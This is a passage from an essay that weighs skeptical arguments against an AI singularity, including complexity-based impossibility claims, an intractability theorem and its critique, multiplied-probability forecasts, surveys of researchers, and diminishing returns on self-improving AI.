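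Simon also distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, chaos in the brain might prevent anyone from making a perfect copy of a particular person. That would be a serious problem for people who hope to live forever as software, but it would not stop anyone from building a new system with human-level intelligence, because such a system doesn't have to think what any existing person would have thought.

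Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that intelligence depends on the brain's complexity, so only a system with the seven marks could be intelligent. Simon answers that digital systems may have them too. While a neural network is learning, its internal settings keep changing, small differences can lead to different results, and it can get stuck in a poor solution that an average over all possible solutions would not reveal. He also mentions lab-grown clusters of living nerve cells. The comparison with software is loose, since a program's variables don't change as open-endedly as a living thing's. But nobody has shown that intelligence requires all seven marks, and one of them, force overlay, seems to have little to do with solving problems.

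### Crows, conversations and puzzles

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's claims are definite enough to compare with the AI systems of 2026. The boldest is that nobody will ever engineer a machine whose general cognitive performance matches even a crow's. In 2002, a New Caledonian crow called Betty, in a laboratory at Oxford, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows also find food, avoid predators and raise their young in constantly changing surroundings. No robot can yet look after itself outdoors as a crow does, so the claim has held up if that is the test.

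But in 2026 AI systems also write software, translate between dozens of languages and solve mathematical problems, none of which a crow can do. The claim that machines cannot reach "even" the level of a crow depends on the assumption that a mind must pass that level to reach ours. Kevin Kelly criticized believers in the singularity for ranking minds on a ladder, and his objection applies here too.

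The book's claims about language have proved less accurate. Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would fit the whole of any conversation. They expected conversation programs to miss puns, or to ask a routine question in response to a cry for help. Today's chatbots usually recognize an emergency, can explain most puns and can follow a conversation for many pages. They also make mistakes that few people would make, so "mastery" may still be too strong a word, but they can do much of what Landgrebe and Smith said they could not.

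Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept their core argument unchanged in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the edition's publicity, the argument already applies to ChatGPT. They maintain that chatbots understand nothing and only compute likely sequences of symbols. Even if this is true, it doesn't vindicate predictions about which replies a program could produce.

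They also class chatbots as narrow AI, arguing that these systems can respond only to prompts that relate to their training material. The ARC puzzles come close to testing this claim. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom the book praises for holding a similar view of AGI, designed them to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

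In 2023 *Your Book Review* described these tasks as still far off. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), up from a best score of about 0.5% at the test's release in March. People can solve all the games. These results count against the idea that software can't deal with anything new. But each game has fixed rules and clear boundaries, as a logic system does, so the results are weaker evidence that software could cope with open surroundings like a crow's.

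### Power without intelligence

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees that AGI is impossible but rejects the title of the book. He thinks that computers may still rule the world, though not literally, because of how they affect the people who use them. He is especially concerned about the "degeneration effect", in which people lose skills that they no longer practise. In 1995, the satellite navigation antenna on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* stopped working properly. The crew trusted the system for about thirty hours while the ship drifted off course, and it ran aground.

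A navigation system can have this effect without being intelligent, so the effect could occur even if AGI is impossible. But Fjelland's concern differs from a singularity in Good's sense, because dependence on machines could change human life a great deal without making the machines any better at designing their successors.

### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij and her colleagues published their theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can draw samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She has to use these samples to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations.

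The standard of success is very low. The program A passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in s, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random choice would be appropriate. The number n is the size of a situation's description, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if one behaviour in a hundred is appropriate and the margin is 1/n, then with n = 1,000 the program has to be right only 1.1% of the time. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

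According to the theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for size n. If the number of steps is n², a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it is 2ⁿ, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to finish, and increasing the size by one would double the time. A faster computer therefore helps very little, so a result of this kind would be a more lasting barrier than a shortage of chips.

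The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. Given sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, the task is to decide whether some short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. We could give it the questions as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", and test the program it found on new questions. If the program beat chance, we would know that a good short program exists. If the method kept failing to find one, we could conclude that none exists. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If, as most computer scientists believe, a large family of hard problems has no fast solution, that is impossible, and so she cannot have such a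 method.

### Does human behaviour have to be hard to learn?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof works only if the samples in any case of Perfect-vs-Chance can stand in for samples of human behaviour. But those samples could follow any pattern. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, but a fast method may still be able to learn human behaviour.

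A short program that contains a cipher's secret key can decode every message, but with a good cipher nobody knows a practical way to find that program from samples of coded text. Human conversation, by contrast, has many regularities that a learner can use. Some words usually follow certain others, questions tend to get answers, and people in similar situations often do similar things. A learning method could therefore fail completely on ciphers and still learn a great deal about people.

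The definition of the problem also doesn't mention anything specific to humans. If we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with the labels "cat" and "dog", the same reasoning implies that learning to tell cats from dogs is intractable. That is true in the worst case, where the labels follow some deliberately obscure rule, but computers learned to label real photographs of cats and dogs years ago. Rapaport had made a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith. A problem that is intractable in general can have many cases that people solve, such as finding the shortest route for a particular delivery van.

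Chatbots already behave appropriately far more often than a program that picks its replies at random, which is evidence that human behaviour isn't like a cipher. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns how the work grows as situations become larger, not whether someone can succeed at a particular size.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. They would also have to account for inductive biases, a learning method's tendencies to favour some patterns over others when several fit the data. A network for recognizing images, for example, may work on the assumption that neighbouring points in a picture belong together. A method whose biases suit human behaviour might learn it much faster than one that has to be able to learn any pattern.

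Children learn to behave like humans within a few years, which is a good reason to take biases seriously. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task. That would mean learning is feasible for a learner with the right preparation, leaving the question of whether engineers can provide it. The researchers could also say, correctly, that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn, though the theorem doesn't settle whether it is.

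### Machines unlike humans

Even if both results were sound, the theorem would apply only to machines that learn to behave like humans from samples of human behaviour, not to machines that learn by trying things and measuring the results. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Other kinds of learning are also intractable in the worst case, but Guerzhoy's objection would apply to a skeptical argument based on that too.

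Landgrebe and Smith's argument is broader, since they think any machine as capable as a person would need adequate models of the complex systems around it. But much of the work of improving AI happens inside computers, which they classify as logic systems. A program that searches for a faster algorithm or a better chip layout can measure its success directly, without predicting the weather, the stock market or a conversation. Even if no machine ever had a brain like ours or could live like a crow, Good's feedback loop could begin if such machines came to outperform people at AI research as a whole.

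The two authors could answer with Jaeger's point that algorithms cannot match people when the problem itself is unclear. That is a reasonable basis for doubting that such machines will exist, but not a mathematical proof that they can't. A skeptic can still argue that human-level AI is only one of many conditions for a singularity, and that they are unlikely to all be met.

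## Do many uncertain conditions make a singularity improbable?

A skeptic who can't show that a singularity is impossible may still be able to show that it is unlikely. A singularity might require better algorithms, far more chips and electricity, investors willing to pay for them, and several decades without a major war or a worldwide ban on AI research. Any of these could fail. Even if each condition will probably hold, the chance that all of them hold may be small, and it shrinks as the list grows. This is the most direct argument that many uncertain factors make a singularity implausible.

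### Multiplying the odds

Two conditions are independent if whether one holds does not change the chance that the other holds. The probability that several independent conditions all hold is the product of their probabilities. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each therefore have a joint probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% each, the joint probability is about 35%, and at 50% each, it is about 0.1%. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about every condition and still expect at least one to fail.

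In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a detailed estimate of this kind. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They divided its arrival by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
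| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Doing one person's work costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% |
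| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The number of steps matters less than it seems to, because removing the last five, which multiply to 38%, would raise the product to only about 1%. Raising the estimate for running costs from 16% to 80% would have a much larger effect, bringing the product to 2%. The two authors' reasons for thinking cheap operation so unlikely are therefore a better place to start challenging the result than the number of steps.

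The choice of date matters even more. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders pointed out that it gave 41% for 2100, about a hundred times its figure for 2043. His own guess for 2053 was 3%, because ten more years would give companies time to build chip factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks. A long list of conditions can be good evidence that something will take a long time without being good evidence that it will never happen.

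### Conditions that share a cause

Allowing for the earlier steps was necessary because conditions like these are not independent. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A holds. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer only when A makes no difference to B.

The difference can be large. Suppose again that ten conditions each have an 80% chance of holding. If they always hold or fail together, the chance that all ten hold is 80%. If their failures are spread out so that at least one condition always fails, the chance is zero. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so they only show that the chance of all ten holding is between 0% and 80%.

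In a less extreme case, AI progress is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. Each condition has a 95% chance of holding if progress is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard, which is still 80% overall. But all ten hold 60% of the time in the easy case and 1% of the time in the hard case, or about 31% on average, nearly three times the figure for independent conditions.

The conditions for advanced AI seem to share causes. Better algorithms attract investment, which pays for chips and power stations. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) add that belief can have the same effect, because companies and governments that expect AGI compete to build it first and so help create the conditions it needs. When a reader objected to multiplying such closely linked factors, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that several of them were "massively correlated".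 They said their 46% estimate for chips and power already assumed success in the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded is the correct method, though nobody can check whether they raised the figure enough.

A link between conditions can also lower their joint probability. A dramatic success in AI might frighten governments into banning further research, or start a conflict over chip factories. Meeting the earlier conditions would then make the later ones less likely.

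### More than one route

Multiplication also assumes that every condition on the list is necessary. If there are several ways to reach a singularity, one can fail without ruling it out. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological enhancement of the brain, but they are probably not independent. If research gets too hard for any mind to speed it up much, smarter people would face the same difficulty as smarter machines. A shared cause of failure like this lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds. For example, if there were five routes, each with a 10% chance of success, that chance would be only 10% if they always succeeded or failed together, compared with 50% if no two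 could succeed together.

Success in one area can also make up for a shortfall in another. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, comparing it to a mistake about adding random numbers. If five quantities vary independently around their averages on a bell-shaped curve, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is one half. Similarly, unusually efficient software could compensate for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities and had never assumed that AI could not greatly outperform the brain, and the critic conceded that part of the charge was unfair. For any list of conditions, though, a skeptic still has to show that each item is a requirement and not just one way of meeting a requirement.

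### Too many stages, or too good a story

Some people think that splitting an event into stages makes it look less likely than it is, even when the person doing it knows about conditional probability. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an article that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

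His victory alone doesn't prove that Silver's 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is stronger evidence of a mistake. A candidate who has already cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so he is likely to clear the next two. It is hard to imagine in advance how much four surprises in a row would change our opinion.

Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities because they don't want to seem overconfident. If someone writes 80% at each of ten stages where 98% would be right, these small errors reduce the final answer from 82% to 11%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that the method gives systematically low answers, although its author is only 75% confident of this. One election cannot establish a general bias, especially since people remember Silver's estimate because it failed.

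Whether splitting lowers or raises the estimated probability of a singularity also depends on which outcome we split. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for a hundred years. If we give survival a reasonable-sounding 99% chance in each year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. A believer in the singularity could use the same method. There is no singularity this century only if there is none in any year, so a 1% chance each year would make a singularity more likely than not.

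If someone slightly overestimates the chance of each route to an outcome and lists enough routes, almost any outcome will look likely. TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

Skeptics can answer that people are more often fooled by good stories. Psychologists have tested this with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned about social justice. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reports that 85% to 95% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students found the more detailed option more convincing even though the added detail made it less probable.

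The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, accuses believers in the singularity of a similar mistake. In 2002, for example, people could send a computer two bits a minute by thought alone, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. But sending the bits took intense concentration, and Nordmann argues that removing this limit would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain. The forecast therefore depended on progress in another science, which could not be seen from the trend. He thinks experts often miss such conditions because they are strict about extraordinary claims in their own field but have to take their colleagues' word for claims in other fields.

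Later events support both Nordmann and the people he criticized. The 2020 date was wrong, but in 2023 two teams reported brain implants that allowed paralysed people to produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The hidden condition Nordmann described was real, but the implants avoided much of the difficulty by picking up signals from the patients' attempts to speak.

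### Nielsen's three steps

An estimate with only three steps shows how little this method can settle. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, an essay from around 2010, considers three events:

- A: within a hundred years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
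- C: the result transforms the world beyond recognition.

Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of a singularity is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could defend values from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third, which puts the probability between 0.2% and just over 70%. For people with more moderate views, he suggests 0.2 to 0.8 for each of the first two and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, which gives a range of about 1% to 50%.

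He excludes more extreme values because they would require knowledge nobody has. Giving human-level AI a 1% chance within a century, he says, would take deep insight into how human thought works. He also mentions a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

A commenter objected that anyone could lower the result by adding steps, such as a requirement that the new machines take an interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that the result would not change, because P(C | B) would become the product of two new factors. The algebra is correct, but the commenter answered that people estimate each step separately. If Nielsen gave each new factor the range he had given the old one, 0.2 to 0.9, their product would run from 0.04 to 0.81, and the bottom of his range would fall to a fifth of what it was.

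The caution that Nielsen recommends also makes the multiple-stage fallacy possible. If reasonable people must stay away from 1% and 99%, a longer list of conditions always gives a lower probability. Even with his own three steps, the highest answer is more than 360 times the lowest. The calculation can help two people who accept the same chance of human-level AI see that they differ over B, for example, but it doesn't show which of them is right. AI progress since he wrote doesn't settle the matter either, because it mostly makes low values for A harder to defend.

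### What ignorance justifies

Another commenter worried that Nielsen's reasoning would let anyone assign a respectable probability to any fantasy that nobody knew much about. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's example was a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. Nielsen considered a teapot orbiting Saturn and explained why it is very improbable. Only a few spacecraft have gone there, and engineers controlled their weight closely and would have noticed an extra teapot when the craft adjusted its course. We can dismiss the teapot because we know a good deal about how things get to Saturn, but nobody has comparable knowledge about how machines could design better machines.

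It would be just as wrong to conclude that ignorance makes the odds 50–50. If we treat "singularity" and "no singularity" as equally likely, each has a probability of one half. But if we divide the first into a singularity through AI and one through enhanced brains, and treat all three possibilities as equally likely, the probability of "no singularity" falls to a third, even though we have learned nothing new.

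In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argues that ignorance favours the skeptic, because the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover an unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He grants that he can't say what that reason would be. But the lack of a known counterargument becomes less reassuring as the forecast gets longer, and he notes that most pre-1950 predictions about the twenty-first century now seem quaint. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

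Yudkowsky replied under Aaronson's post that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Before anyone knows how to do something, it feels equally hard whether it is five years off or a hundred. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. But the same ignorance has also misled optimists. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

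Aaronson's argument is stronger as a case against early dates. Someone who has no idea when an event will happen should spread its probability over a long period. If I think there is a 50% chance of a singularity in the next thousand years, and no century seems likelier than another, then this century gets only 5%. Ignorance about timing therefore lowers the probability of a singularity by any particular date, until there is evidence that the necessary parts are being developed.

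Ignorance about what happens along the way does not by itself support the skeptic, because believers claim it too. Vinge held that nobody can predict what follows superhuman intelligence. According to Fisher and Severini, he also wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to it could not yet be predicted, and that this was not important. He was far more confident that it would happen than his knowledge justified. But a skeptic who starts from the same ignorance needs a further reason to think the unknown factors will mostly hinder it.

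### Who has to prove what?

Many skeptics would reply that they don't need a further reason, because the burden of proof is on whoever makes the extraordinary claim. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker said in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes him as adding that being able to picture a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". As a child he had heard about domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, and none had arrived.

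Pinker is right that imagining something doesn't make it likely. But people also imagined Moon landings and video calls before they happened, so a list of failed fantasies doesn't make a singularity unlikely. Several of his examples failed partly because few people would have paid for them, whereas machines that can do research would have plenty of buyers. Good also proposed a mechanism, which may not work, but pointing out that it is imaginary isn't enough to refute it.

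Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects AI to transform society has to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that we could recognize it, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. People who call the transformation inevitable must be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini compare that certainty to faith. This is a fair criticism of Vinge and Kurzweil, but it is less damaging to someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of the transformation, or to Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a long exponential trend.

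Stronger claims should carry a heavier burden of proof, including confident claims by skeptics. Modis once fitted an S-curve to the growth of Internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini note that Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

We can also ask what probability to assign to a singularity before looking at any specific evidence. One old method is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries without a singularity, so the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. But we could instead count years since AI research began as a field in 1956. After 70 years without a singularity, the rule gives a chance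 of 74/145, or 51%, that one will happen in the 74 years left before the end of 2100.

Neither figure deserves much trust. The lower one comes from counting the Stone Age, when nobody could have built a computer, as 3,000 centuries of failed attempts. The higher one depends on the assumption that AI research is the kind of activity that eventually succeeds. But the starting probability can greatly affect the conclusion. To get from 1 in 3,000 to even odds, we would need evidence that is about 3,000 times more likely if a singularity is coming than if it isn't.

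Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he says that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than people might think. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, particularly systems that can automate all the work needed to speed up science and technology. To choose between his view and Pinker's, we have to decide whether our century is comparable to earlier ones, and we cannot use the rule of succession to decide that.

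### What AI researchers have said

Neither multiplying probabilities nor choosing starting odds settles the matter, so people often turn to expert opinion. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. One question described an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chances at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

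The 29% is the share of researchers who found the argument more likely right than wrong, not the probability of a singularity. The argument assumes that AI does nearly all research, and the researchers were not judging whether that would ever happen. "Unlikely" also covered probabilities of up to 40%, so many of the doubters were not dismissing the idea.

The time limit in a question also greatly affects the answers. In the same survey, the median respondent saw a 20% chance that progress would become dramatically faster within two years of human-level machine intelligence. When a 2022 repeat allowed thirty years, the median was 80%. By then, the median answer on the intelligence explosion argument had moved to "about even". Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

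For a more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked fewer people but recorded their reasons. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, ever faster, until the process no longer needs people.

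Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement in AI, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter. Another participant, who worked at a leading AI company, expected gradual change instead of a sudden breakthrough.

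Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Those from the companies attributed this gap to having watched earlier objections fail one after another, but also said that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies. More skeptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Academics also have reason to avoid the subject, since one said that raising it could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

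These numbers do not show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and only 25 agreed to take part. People who consider the subject silly rarely write papers about it or agree to an hour-long interview. Fisher and Severini raise the same problem about an earlier survey of AI experts that Bostrom relied on. In that survey, 31% of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organizers had run. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree. Even the people most willing to discuss an intelligence explosion disagreed about whether it would be fast.

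### A forecast of AGI is not a forecast of a singularity

Most published forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, not whether a singularity will follow. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) thinks AI could meet a definition precise enough for a forecasting question and still not change the world very much, even if it would have looked like magic to earlier generations. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which transformed society but not faster than people could adapt. Sanders likewise considers AGI by 2043 far more likely than the cheap, general kind covered by his 0.4% estimate.

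To turn a forecast for AGI into a forecast for a singularity, we need the probability that AGI would lead to one. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2060, and thinks it would set off an intelligence explosion in 30% of those cases, should put the chance of a singularity by that route at 18%. People who agree on the first probability can differ widely on the second. Thorstad, for example, would put the second very low because he expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last. A singularity could also be more likely than AGI, since a machine that was good at AI research but poor at most other things might start the feedback loop without counting as AGI.

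## Would self-improving AI speed up or run into diminishing returns?

Good's argument holds only if a machine can design a better machine and each improvement adds enough research ability to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Otherwise, the process slows to ordinary progress. Many skeptics accept that machines may outdo people at research but still expect this slowdown, because the problems could get harder faster than the researchers get better. Economists have studied this question for decades, so the dispute draws on data and equations as well as analogies.

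### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves called this slowdown the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that the brake would slow research toward that understanding. They allowed that a singularity might happen, but only after a very long time.

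Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He mainly argued that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He calculated that the genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, compresses to about 50 million bytes, and concluded that most of the brain's detail must come from repeating a much smaller pattern. But short instructions can still be very hard to understand. Nobody could model the roundworm's behaviour, even though its genome is far shorter than ours.

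AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of the argument, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. AI companies took the third way, and their systems now write programs and prove theorems although nobody has explained human cognition. The brake on brain science has therefore held AI back much less than Allen and Greaves expected. It could still apply to AI research if each advance takes more specialized knowledge than the last.

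### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, had earlier published a similar list. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he reexamined both lists and found the arguments weaker than they had seemed.

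| Argument | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thought faster still could not play chess | Nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and a faster chip can do new things, such as recognizing live speech |
| Anthropocentrism | Human intelligence is one point on a spectrum, and nothing makes it the tipping point | In theory, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a computer can, so the human level may be special |
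| Meta-intelligence | Skill at a task is different from the ability to improve that skill | A machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research |
| Diminishing returns | Gains may shrink so fast that their total stays small | Shrinking gains can add up without limit |
| Limits of intelligence | Physics, or complexity itself, may set a ceiling | The ceiling may be too far away to matter |
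| Computational complexity | No amount of speed solves an undecidable problem | A superintelligence does not have to solve those |

Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh's dog analogy is speculative, but the analogy supports a narrower conclusion than Walsh draws. Speed can't give a mind an ability it lacks. But if a machine can already do AI research as well as a person, running it fifty times faster produces about a year of thinking in a week, whether or not we call the result more intelligent.

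Walsh's meta-intelligence argument distinguishes doing a task from improving the method used to do it. He considers it one of his strongest arguments, and Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of the six. Walsh pointed out that networks had become much better at recognizing speech without improving deep learning, the method behind them, which people had improved by hand. That was true in 2016, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes systems such as AlphaEvolve that discover algorithms which engineers then use to develop AI. The gap between doing a task and improving the method has therefore narrowed, though discovering a faster algorithm is a small part of designing a better AI system.

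Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a system whose gains halve each time. If it starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, it can improve forever without ever reaching 2. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose total eventually passes any limit. The total grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term took a year, that growth would be too slow to call an explosion. Whether diminishing returns would prevent an explosion therefore depends on how fast the returns diminish and how long each step takes.

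François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, and most people with extremely high IQs do nothing extraordinary. Much of what we call human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. On this view, upgrading the brain alone soon stops helping, because the environment limits what a brain can do.

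Chollet added that civilization already improves itself without exploding. He thought physics made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, although far more physicists worked in the later period. But the choice of period matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years, population growth sped up roughly in proportion to population, as if more people meant more ideas and more ideas meant more people. Physicists' discoveries do not produce more physicists in that way. An AI system that made AI cheaper to run would directly add to the number of AI researchers, and its owners could also give it the library, computers and laboratory that Chollet says a mind needs.

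### Eighteen times the research effort

Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest skeptical case about growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He concludes that a singularity is improbable but does not claim that it is physically impossible.

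Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take longer however good the angler is. He cites figures from several industries. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

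The figure closest to AI comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971, so chips improved steadily only because companies kept adding people and money.

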